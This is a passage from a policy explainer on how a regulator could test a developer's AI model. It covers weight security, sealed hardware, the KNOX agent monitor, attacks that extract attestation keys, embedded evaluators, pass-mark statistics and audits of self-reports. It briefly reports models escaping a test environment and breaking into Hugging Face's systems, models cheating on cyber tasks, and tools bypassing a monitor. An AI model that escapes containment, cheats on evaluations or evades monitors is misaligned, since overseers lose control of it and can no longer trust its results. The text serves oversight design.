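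The regulator can reduce the risk of theft, partly because the file is so large. If it limited all outgoing traffic from the test facility to one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to send out Larkfield's weights, and somebody might notice in that time. RAND also observes that most people who use weights don't need to read the whole file, so an organisation can make them work through interfaces that resist copying. That applies to government testers too. But Larkfield would still have to trust that the regulator deleted the file afterwards, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

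### Working on the developer's machines

If testers work on the developer's premises, the weights don't have to be moved. Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms in which testers have unrestricted white-box access but can't take the model away. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

Testers could still leave with smaller secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of a developer's most valuable know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Casper and colleagues think a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them. Confidentiality agreements and bans on conflicts of interest, which financial auditors already work under, would reduce the risk from testers.

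Because Larkfield, the developer, runs the machines, it could record the regulator's questions or connect the testers to a safer model than the one it plans to sell. The regulator could prevent this by bringing its own servers into Larkfield's building. Larkfield would load the weights, check that no data left the room, and keep the storage drives afterward. The regulator would then control the test without taking the weights away. However, moving four or more servers for every test is expensive, and the regulator would have to erase its questions from the drives before leaving.

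Remote access is cheaper and faster. The developer gives the testers accounts with extra permissions, which may let them retrain the model on their own data, read its activations or see the probability of each possible next token. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so the testers depend on what the developer has built. In July, for example, hosting arrangements limited the American and British institutes to a selection of cyber tests on Kimi K3.

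Every extra permission also reveals something about the model. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Casper and colleagues say that some combinations of weights and activations would let a tester reconstruct the weights, so they suggest a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone rules on the objection. They also describe a proposal in which testers develop their tests with full access to a mock model, and the developer then runs the finished tests on the real one.

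The wrong people can get hold of a login. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that the company was releasing to only a few users. The group used the model but did not steal the weights. This kind of breach is serious, but the company can end it by closing the account.

### How sealed hardware works

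Sealed hardware is meant to remove the choice between exposing the weights and exposing the questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a procedure for it, which would work like this for Larkfield:

1. The sealed processor starts a published program that both sides have inspected, and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and that key never leaves the processor.
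2. The processor issues an attestation, which states which program it started and what its public key is. It signs this with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. Larkfield and the regulator each check the signature and confirm that the program is the one they agreed on.
4. Larkfield encrypts its weights so that only this processor can read them. The regulator does the same with its test code and questions.
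5. The processor decrypts both, computes their hashes and runs the test.
6. It releases a single overall result, with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the weights, code and questions. The statement goes into a public log.

Users could later request a similar statement from the machines that serve them, as one way to check that those machines are running the approved model.

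Releasing only a single number per test run protects the weights well. A dishonest tester could write test code that hides pieces of the weights in its results, but a percentage with two decimal places holds only about 13 bits, so extracting two terabytes would take more than a trillion runs.

This protection limits what the regulator can learn. If Larkfield's model complied with 12 requests out of 1,000, the regulator wouldn't see which ones, or whether the grading program had misjudged some of them. Test code can in principle retrain the model or examine its activations inside the sealed processor, but testers have to write the code in advance and can't follow up on an odd result as they could in a secure room.

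A partial remedy is what Brännvall and colleagues call an airlock, where a reviewer checks every output before it leaves a secure environment. The reviewer could let selected answers through. But if Larkfield's own staff reviewed the outputs, they would learn the regulator's questions, so the reviewer would have to be someone both sides trust.

### What sealed hardware costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's sealed processors and tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The processors had no GPUs and little memory, so the team rounded the model's weights to 4 bits each. The rounded model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge. The unrounded model scored 58.9% on an ordinary GPU, although the rounding may not explain the whole gap. A regulator that tests a rounded model is testing a slightly different model from the product,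 even if the hardware certifies, as it does in this design, that the rounded file came from the original.

The prototype was also slow, producing 1.84 tokens a second compared with the GPU's 202. At that speed, a thousand answers of a thousand tokens would take more than six days, compared with about 80 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the extra cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for ordinary processors that aren't sealed. At their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the sealed processor, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU.

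Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on an eight-GPU server with the sealed mode on, then off. The sealed mode reduced speed by 1 to 3% when they had configured the software well, and by 30 to 40% when they had not. Training was 10 to 13% slower, which is tolerable for a tester who wants to retrain a model. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but they describe their set-up in detail and changed only the sealed mode between runs.

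Larkfield's model would not fit on that server. Its eight GPUs have 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, or 1,464 in total, and the model's weights need 2,000. The regulator could round the weights to one byte each, which would halve their size but change the model again. Or it could connect two sealed servers. Asad and Grunseid expect this set-up to be harder, but they did not measure it.

### KNOX, a sealed test for agents

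The tests in *Attestable Audits* consist of questions and answers. An agent also sends emails, opens files and runs programs, and a regulator may want a trustworthy record of these actions. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), published in October, describes a way to produce one. The design is meant for the "regulatory sandboxes" that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up, where companies can test AI systems under supervision before selling them.

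In KNOX, one model reads the user's request and writes a plan listing every action that a second model, the agent, should take. A monitoring program compares each action with the plan and the applicable rules before the agent takes it, and blocks any action that doesn't match. Everything runs inside sealed hardware. KNOX adds each action and decision to a chain of hashes, so removing or changing one entry would alter the final hash, which the hardware signs. Several regulators can check the record independently without seeing the weights.

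The prototype ran agents built on three open models with 8 to 14 billion weights. Duddu and colleagues gave the agents simulated tools and planted malicious instructions in the material they read. The monitor blocked every action that departed from the plan and allowed every action that followed it. This is largely because the monitor is designed to require an exact match, so it would also block a harmless change of plan.

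The monitor was less reliable when it had to interpret the law. In these tests, another language model judged whether an agent's disclosure of personal data violated European privacy law or American health privacy law. The monitor blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the agents, but only 81.8% of those by the third, which was built on Gemma-3-12B. It allowed 90 to 96% of the lawful disclosures.

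A compromised tool can also bypass the monitor by making requests directly to the computer's operating system. Of 100 cases of unauthorised requests, the monitor alone stopped 74. With added restrictions in the operating system, KNOX stopped all of them. The hardware's signature does not yet prove that these restrictions were in place, and Duddu and colleagues leave that for future work.

The checking added less than 1% to the running time, on top of the overhead of the sealed hardware. Duddu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could allow deployment only if the share of blocked actions stays below a threshold. That would measure how well an agent keeps to its instructions, but it would reveal little about whether the agent could build a cyberattack if instructed to, which is closer to what a regulator of frontier models wants to know.

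### How sealed hardware fails

The guarantees depend on the secret key behind the attestation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. They placed a device between the processor and its memory to observe the encrypted data. Intel's encryption always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same encrypted value. They could therefore build a dictionary of encrypted values, watch the processor sign a statement, and work out the key from the entries that appeared.

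Anyone with the key can sign a false attestation for any machine. If the hardware stood in Larkfield's building, a dishonest engineer could certify an excellent result for a test that never ran. The engineer could also pose as the sealed processor, send the regulator their own public key, and read the questions the regulator encrypted with it. If the hardware stood in a government building, an official could obtain Larkfield's weights in the same way. Chuang and colleagues also passed the attestation check for Nvidia's sealed GPUs while running programs with no protection.

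According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on current processors with an update. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that the technology isn't meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. The notice lists the Xeon 6 family as affected, and Asad and Grunseid tested a server from that family. Duddu and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from KNOX's guarantees.

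Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors with software alone.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on sealed hardware from several manufacturers. A forger would then have to break all of them to produce a consistent false result. But the weights and questions would be on every machine, so a thief could steal them by breaking into any one.

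A more practical defence is to accept attestations only from particular processors in a guarded building. The regulator and Larkfield could choose a data centre that neither of them runs and each post guards there. Sealed hardware would protect the secrets from hackers and curious administrators, and the guards would prevent physical attacks. This is safer than trusting the other party, but much weaker than a guarantee based on mathematics alone.

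### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a middle course in which independent evaluators work inside AI companies, usually in their offices. The evaluators would have about the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. The weights would stay with the company, but the evaluators could see far more than visitors who run a fixed set of tests.

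There have been two trials. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

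The OpenAI visit shows that being allowed into a developer's office doesn't guarantee access to its systems. The evaluators couldn't send questions to the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A company that refused a request for information would have to give its reasons. To protect trade secrets, it could supervise the evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work and make them wait before joining a competitor. Serious concerns would go to the company's board, and eventually to a government body if nobody else dealt with them.

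The proposal is mainly about how companies use AI internally and includes no pass mark, but it could still fill a gap in release testing. A regulator can thoroughly test a file it receives and still not know whether that is the file Larkfield intends to sell. Evaluators who can follow a model from training to release are much better able to find out. The SAFE AI Act would give government employees similar access, which they could combine with tests on the regulator's own servers in the same building.

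For Larkfield's most dangerous models, that combination seems better than a permanent government copy because it allows nearly all the same tests without creating a second store of weights. A government copy is easier to justify for models that would do little harm if stolen, or that anyone can already download, such as GLM-5.2.

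## Setting the pass mark and designing the regulator's own test

Once the regulator can run Larkfield's model, it needs a test of its own. It has to choose a harm to prevent, a measurable proxy for that harm, the cases to draw from, a pass mark, the number of trials, and a rule for developers that fail and try again. It should make these choices before it sees any results, because a regulator that picks the pass mark afterwards can approve or refuse almost any model. NAAIMES calls this preregistration and considers it best practice.

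### From a harm to something measurable

Suppose the regulator wants to stop criminals from using Larkfield's model to break into hospital computers. It can't count break-ins before release, so it counts how often the model complies with requests for help with hacking. That count can overstate the risk if the model complies but gives worthless advice, or understate it if the model, like GLM-5.2, refuses most such requests in a chat but still builds an attack step by step as an agent. NAAIMES advises testers to explain why their tasks are relevant to real use and to score distinct abilities separately. Finding a software weakness and writing code to exploit it would then get separate scores.

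The measured failure rate also depends on the scoring rule, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Counting vague or partial help as compliance gives a higher rate than counting only complete instructions. Larkfield's 1% limit therefore has no definite meaning until the regulator publishes the scoring rule.

The regulator must also decide what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which gives 4 harmful cases out of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers. Users receive answers, so the share of harmful answers is more relevant. For Larkfield, one trial will mean one request and one answer.

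### The cases to draw from

A limit that allowed a model to comply with dangerous requests in up to 1% of all requests would be very weak. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a model that complied with every dangerous request would pass with a rate of 0.1%. Larkfield's limit applies to a defined class of dangerous requests, so the regulator has to describe that class (topics, languages, wording styles, and how common each should be) and then sample from it at random.

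Public test sets are a poor substitute. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user messages and found that the requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Most users aren't attackers, so the sets may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. A regulator could ask developers for requests their filters have blocked.

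The class should include several wordings of each request. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes in syntax made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time.

In February 2026 NIST published statistical guidance that separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions that the set represents. A release decision depends on the second figure, which is less certain because a different draw of questions would have given a different score.

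### Choosing the pass mark

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test would then check whether the system meets that rate. They want to separate the value judgement about what rate is acceptable from the engineering. They follow the example of aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

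They also say that no major AI framework gives a number for acceptable risk. China's rules for chatbots are at least a partial exception. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, has been in force since November 2025. It keeps the earlier mark of 90% acceptable answers and sets two marks for refusals, each measured on at least 300 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

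Larkfield's rule needs something like that last mark, because a model that refused everything would meet the 1% limit. Even then, a developer might meet both limits by mixing two models that each break one.

The 90% mark is an average over 31 types of risk. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions but only 20 for some types, so a model that failed every question of one such type could lose as little as one percentage point. Bornstein and colleagues also allow a regulator to combine several measures into one weighted score, which could hide a failure in the same way. For serious harms, it is safer to set a separate mark for each category and require the model to pass them all.

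Each pass mark should depend on how many requests people will send and how much harm one answer can do. If Larkfield's model received a million dangerous requests a year and answered 1% of them, it would give 10,000 answers. That might be tolerable for advice on picking locks, but it would not be for advice on growing a pathogen. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would reduce the number to 10.

### How many trials

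If a model complies with a share p of requests, the chance that it refuses n independent requests in a row is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, this chance first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 refusals in a row support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The 95% confidence means that a model that complies with 1% or more of requests would refuse all 299 less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that Larkfield's model is below 1%, which would also depend on how likely that was before the test.

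A model can also pass with some failures if the test is larger. If it complied with 10 requests out of 2,000, the measured rate would be 0.5% and the 95% upper bound about 0.85%, still under the limit.

The number of failure-free trials needed to show that a model meets a limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by that limit. A limit of 1 in 100,000 therefore needs about 300,000 trials. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a limit of one in a billion, the figure used for flight control, needs about three billion.

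Running 300,000 requests would cost about $1,500 at the price RAND estimated in 2024. Writing 300,000 requests that really differ from one another and grading the answers reliably is much harder.

A measured rate below 1% is not enough for approval. If the regulator passed any model with fewer than ten compliances in 1,000, it would approve a model with a true rate of 1.2% about 24% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, it can allow at most four. The table shows how many compliances the regulator can allow in tests of different sizes and the chance that a model would pass.

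| Requests | Most compliances allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3% | 44% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 4% | 79% | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 5% | over 99% | over 99% |

All four tests protect the public about equally well from a model at the limit, and the larger ones mainly protect the developer from having an acceptable model rejected. A model with half the permitted rate would fail the 299-request test 78% of the time, but almost never the 10,000-request test. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying automated control systems, also finds that the number of trials needed grows rapidly as a system's failure rate approaches the limit. A developer whose model is only slightly better than required should therefore expect a long test.

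If a regulator instead approves every model unless the test proves it harmful, harmful models can get through. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an updated model that was slightly worse than the rules allowed in one of 32 categories, with 512 test examples in each. A rule that blocked the update only when the test detected harm released it 99.7% of the time, while a rule that required evidence of safety in every category released it 2.6% of the time. Under the first rule, a developer benefits from a small and noisy test, because noise makes harm harder to detect.

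These calculations assume independent trials. Test writers often produce many requests from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 requests per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand requests then count as about 294, which is slightly too few to show a rate below 1% even if the model refuses them all. The correction is approximate, but it shows why adding templates helps more than adding variants of each.

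### Several tests at once

Suppose the regulator runs 20 independent tests, one for each category, and each test wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time. The chance that a sound model fails at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The regulator could keep that chance below 5% by cutting each test's false-alarm rate to 0.25%, but doing this by loosening the pass marks would also lead it to approve more bad models.

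False approvals don't build up in this way if a model has to pass every test. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model that breaks the limit in one category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test, however many other tests there are. The regulator can therefore keep each pass mark at 95% confidence and use larger tests to make sound models less likely to fail.

For example, assume Larkfield's model has a true rate of 0.1% in all 20 categories, a tenth of what the rule allows. If each category has 299 requests and the model must refuse them all, it will pass all 20 tests only about once in 400 attempts. If each has 1,000 requests and the model may comply with up to four, it will pass all 20 about 93% of the time. This raises the total from about 6,000 requests to 20,000, which seems worthwhile to make rejecting a good model much less likely.

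### Trying again after a failure

A model that fails exactly 1% of requests passes the 299-request test 5% of the time. If the developer may submit it ten times, with new questions each time, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once. A developer can get the same advantage by preparing many versions and submitting them all. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, testing 100 bad versions and releasing any one that passed led to a bad release 97.5% of the time.

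A developer that fails should be able to fix the problem and resubmit. The regulator can allow this and still keep its total risk of false approval within 5% by dividing that risk among all the attempts. It might allow 2.5% for the first attempt and 1.25% for the second, and keep halving the figure for each later one. Larkfield's model would then need 368 clean answers to pass on its first attempt, 437 on the second and 505 on the third.

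Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, tested this kind of rule on "skills", which are files of instructions that AI agents read. In their simulation, a useless skill submitted 20 times got through 42.4% of the time when the error limit applied to each attempt separately, and 2.4% of the time when all the attempts shared one limit. For this to work, the regulator has to recognise related submissions, since Larkfield could change a model slightly and present it as a new product.

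Checking results during a test creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Chettupalli and Dingari found that repeating a common statistical test after each new result, and stopping at the first success, admitted useless skills 20 to 34.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. To avoid this, the regulator can fix the number of trials in advance or use a method that allows early stopping.

In one such method, the regulator starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on each answer at odds that would be fair if the model's true compliance rate were exactly 1%. If it bets everything on refusal, it multiplies its money by 1/0.99 at each refusal and loses it all at the first compliance. When the true rate is 1% or more, these bets make no profit on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, whenever the regulator decides to stop. If the model refuses every time, the money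 passes $20 at the 299th answer, the same number as in the fixed test. Smaller bets would let the regulator keep going after a few compliances.

### Public, secret and freshly written questions

Public test questions are the obvious choice for checking a developer's self-reported results or finding a mistake in the test set-up, because the developer, the regulator and outside researchers can all run them and compare results. Many people can also look for faults in the questions. But they are a poor basis for approval, since a developer can train a model on them.

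The questions that determine approval should be secret. They stay secret only if the developer can't observe the test, so *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes running it on sealed hardware. According to *LLM Olympiad* (2026), however, secrecy prevents outsiders from auditing the test or telling why a score has changed.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) suggests ways to reduce that drawback. The organisers replace a fixed share of the questions in every round and publish hashes of the questions and answers before the test. When the organisers later release the retired questions, anyone can check them against the hashes and judge whether they were fair.

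Freshly written questions are best for a second attempt, and whenever the old ones may have leaked. Chettupalli and Dingari describe how to generate them without either side controlling the choice:

1. The developer's entry goes on a public record as a hash, so nobody can alter it unnoticed.
2. The tester picks a secret number and publishes its hash.
3. A public source later issues a random number that nobody could have predicted.
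4. A program combines the two numbers and generates the questions from the result.
5. After the test, the tester reveals the secret number so that others can repeat the calculation.

The developer can't prepare for these questions, and the tester can't choose hard ones for a company it dislikes. But a tester could leak the secret number. The method also needs a program that can write good questions, which is realistic for mathematics or coding. Experts would have to write the questions about dangerous biology, so the regulator would need to keep a large bank of those questions in reserve.

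### NIST's platform

On 27 July 2026, NIST began the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests submitted models on private data. According to NIST, outside organisations supply the data sets and a task for each. NIST runs the models in an isolated environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

At launch, the platform had three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* list their subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually but has set no dates for its later phases.

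The platform shows that a US agency can accept models and test them on data that developers haven't seen. It falls far short of an approval test, because participation is voluntary, there is no pass mark, and none of the first three subjects measures a dangerous ability. NIST also warns that results on these tasks may not hold for new data and that a published result is not an endorsement.

### Searching for the worst case

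All these guarantees hold only if the requests are independent draws from the right population and nobody chooses them to make the model fail. An attacker does choose them, and may find an unusual string of characters that a random test would miss. If somebody posted that string online, others could add it to dangerous requests, and Larkfield's model might comply with nearly all of them. Levy and Perl's method covers only random failures, as in aviation, and they make no claim about deliberate attacks.

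Dangerous abilities are similar. If a model can design a working cyberattack in one attempt out of 50, a determined user will try 50 times or more, but an average score of 2% would make the ability look negligible. For both attacks and abilities, the regulator has to search for the worst result it can get from the model.

One dangerous result is conclusive, but the absence of any is hard to interpret. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last answer, has run one trial, because the messages are not independent. The regulator would have to start again with different experts to get a second trial.

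How much a regulator can learn from a team's failure to break a model depends on how often the team breaks unsafe models and how often it breaks acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a team can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break Larkfield's model, that result is nine times as likely for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one. If the team could also break 85% of acceptable models, the ratio would fall to 1.5. The regulator can measure how often the team breaks unsafe models by having it attack a model with a known weakness, but the result is weak evidence of how well the team would find kinds of weakness that nobody has yet discovered.

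In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how much testers can conclude when a model fails every attempt at a dangerous task. In their example, the task has four stages, and testers start an agent ten times at the beginning of each stage. It fails all 40 times. If every failure sends a real attacker's agent back to the first stage, this result supports the conclusion that its chance of success is below 1% over up to 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the result supports that conclusion for only 10 attempts. Attackers can often save their progress, so the smaller number may be more realistic.

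Even that result assumes that the agent's chance of success at any stage will never be higher than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test can't check this. An attacker with better tools, or one who has retrained the model, could easily do better.

For these reasons, a percentage is a poor pass mark for resistance to attack. The regulator could instead give the weights to several independent teams of a stated skill level and require that none of them find a working attack within a stated number of hours each. The public would then know how much effort went into the search, although a working attack could still exist.

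### Mistakes by the grader and in the test

People can't read 20,000 answers for every submission, so another AI model usually grades them. When the limit is 1%, small grading errors can change the result. If the grader marks 1% of refusals as compliance, a model that never complies will score about 1% and fail. If the grader misses a quarter of the cases where the model did comply, a model with a true rate of 1.3% will score just under 1% and pass.

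People can easily correct false alarms by reading every answer the grader flags, but the compliances it misses are much harder to find. If people read 299 of the unflagged answers and find no compliance, almost 1% of all unflagged answers could still be compliances, which is about as large as the limit.

NAAIMES recommends checking an AI grader against human judgements on a representative sample and suggests using several graders. The regulator could have people read every answer that either of two graders flags. This works well if the graders make different mistakes, so they should come from different developers, neither of them Larkfield. NAAIMES also mentions prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a small set of human grades to correct the error in a large set of AI grades.

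Faults in a test can lead a regulator to approve an unsafe model or reject a safe one. In a test of hacking ability, a missing tool or a wrong answer key makes a dangerous model look weak. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, a software error that returns blank answers could make an unsafe model look perfect. Other faults make a model look more capable than it is. NAAIMES gives the example of testers leaving the solution in a file the model can find. NIST advises testers to close such loopholes when they design the task and to use AI tools to help review records of the model's actions.

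The regulator can also try the test on models whose results it already knows. If a model with its safeguards removed passes a test of refusals, the test is faulty. Developers should also be able to challenge individual questions, since nobody outside the regulator has been able to check them for faults. An independent expert could review the disputed questions, and the regulator would then retire any the developer had seen.

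## Checking the developer's own report

Larkfield's submission includes a self-report, which might list 40 results on topics from hacking to flattery. A false figure in it can't by itself get the model approved, because the regulator's own score decides whether the model passes. But the regulator won't have time to repeat all 40 tests, so it will rely on Larkfield's results for some of them. It can rerun the others to find out how far to trust those results.

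### What the report has to contain

To rerun a result, the regulator needs to know exactly how Larkfield got it:

- the version of the model, identified by its hash
- the prompts, including the standing instructions
- the tools, the agent program and the limit on computing time
- the number of attempts at each question, and whether the score counts the first, the average or the best
- the scoring rule, with the version and instructions of any AI grader
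- the raw outputs, meaning every answer and, for an agent, a record of every action

Developers' public reports often leave some of this out. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) tracked changes to the figures that OpenAI published when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. The stated hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the technical documentation didn't give the number of test items. The two rates would differ by about two answers on a 100-item test, which could easily be chance, but by 220 answers on a 10,000-item test.

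The raw outputs are especially useful because the regulator can grade them again without running the model. If Larkfield found that the model complied with 16 of 2,000 dangerous requests but reported 10, the lie would turn a fail into a pass, since the limit for a test of that size is 12. Regrading the outputs would expose the lie, unless Larkfield had also replaced the six answers it left out of its count. A rerun that also found 16 wouldn't be enough, because chance could explain the difference between 10 and 16.

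Raw outputs also show how a model earned its score, which matters because models may cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models Britain's AI Security Institute checked for cheating on cyber tasks did so.

### Choosing which results to repeat

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft in the United States, has a similar problem. The manufacturer flies its test programme first and reports the results. Under the FAA's *Order 8110.4C CHG 7* (2023), the agency picks some of those flights for its own test pilots to repeat and uses the results to judge all of the manufacturer's data. Inspectors first check that the test aircraft matches the design.

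The regulator should collect Larkfield's complete report before choosing which results to rerun. If Larkfield knew the choice in advance, it would only need to be honest about those results. The FAA delegates some findings to others and tells its staff not to let applicants know which of those it will review. *Certified Safe* suggests that an AI regulator keep its list secret too, since deception may be harder to detect in AI than in aviation.

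If 3 of Larkfield's 40 results are false and the regulator reruns 10 at random, it has a 59% chance of rerunning at least one false result. The chance that all three are among the 30 it doesn't rerun is 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38, or 41%. The table shows how the chance of rerunning at least one false result rises with more reruns.

| Results rerun, out of 40 | Chance of meeting a false one if 1 is false | If 3 are false | If 6 are false |
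|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 34% | 58% |
| 10 | 25% | 59% | 85% |
| 15 | 38% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 25 | 63% | 95% | over 99% |
| 30 | 75% | 99% | over 99% |

Rerunning a random sample of tests is likely to catch a developer that falsified many results, but it can easily miss a single false one. A developer that falsifies only one result will probably choose one that matters most to the regulator's decision. The regulator should therefore always rerun the results that its decision depends on, along with a random sample of the others.

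These figures also depend on the regulator recognising every false result it reruns. If it recognises only half of them, the 59% falls to 33%.

For comparison, the US Environmental Protection Agency reruns about 15% of carmakers' tests, according to its *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing*. At that rate, the regulator would rerun six of Larkfield's 40 results and have a 39% chance of including at least one of the three false ones. That chance is low for a single model, but a developer that took the same risk with three models in a row would have only a 22% chance of going undetected.

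### Is the gap larger than chance?

Larkfield reports that its model complied with 10 of 2,000 dangerous requests. The regulator runs 2,000 requests of the same kind and counts 30. Together they found 40 compliances in 4,000 requests, or 1%. If both had measured the same model in the same way, chance would typically separate their two rates by about

√(0.01 × 0.99 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)) = 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points.

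The gap between Larkfield's figure of 0.5% and the new figure of 1.5% is about 3.2 times the standard error of the difference. Chance alone produces a gap that large only once or twice in a thousand comparisons. The model also now exceeds the 1% limit, which it would have met on Larkfield's figure.

The regulator should be careful with this calculation. If both sides wrote 25 requests from each template, with the correlation of 0.1 used in the last section, the gap shrinks to about 1.7 standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap at least as large as that about one time in 12. False alarms also become more likely as the regulator makes more comparisons. If it reruns ten honest results and treats any gap of more than two standard errors as suspicious, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. With a threshold of three standard errors, the chance is under 3%.

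Rerunning Larkfield's 2,000 requests gives a more sensitive test, because the choice of requests can no longer cause a difference between the results. Suppose the model complied with 5 requests in both runs, 5 only in Larkfield's run and 25 only in the regulator's. If only chance were at work, the 30 requests with different outcomes should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 25 to 5 would happen about once in 3,000 times. The regulator could also examine those 30 requests, but it would still need new requests to judge the model.

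### Honest reasons for a gap

The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outside tester concerns OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems compiled by the research institute Epoch AI. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10% of the problems.

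Chance can't explain the gap, which is more than four standard errors if OpenAI used the 180 problems in the early version of the set and Epoch used the 290 in a later one. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful agent program, allowed more computing time or tested the model on different problems. OpenAI's research chief had said at the announcement that the company's score came from "aggressive" computing settings. BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

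The model had also changed. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, an OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for cost and speed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark, found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December preview.

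So the 25% was probably accurate for the system OpenAI tested, but a poor guide to the one it sold. A regulator able to rerun the reported test would have run the preview with the stated computing time to see whether the 25% was right, and then run the product with the settings that customers get.

Tools can affect scores even more than they may have for o3. Forlini reports that the ARC Prize Foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% on its ARC-AGI-3 test with a particularly powerful set of tools, and at 63% with the standard set. A developer could therefore report the first figure and a regulator get the second without either making a mistake.

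When a regulator's score differs from the developer's, the regulator's test set-up may be the unusual one. CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, tend to be lower than other testers' scores. It thinks this is probably due to its instructions to the model, its agent program and its limit on computing.

### Selective reporting

A developer can mislead with figures that are all correct. In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights. DeepSeek's reported results placed the model about level with leading American models from two months earlier. CAISI's tests placed it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so CAISI and DeepSeek seem to agree on how well the model does on a given test.

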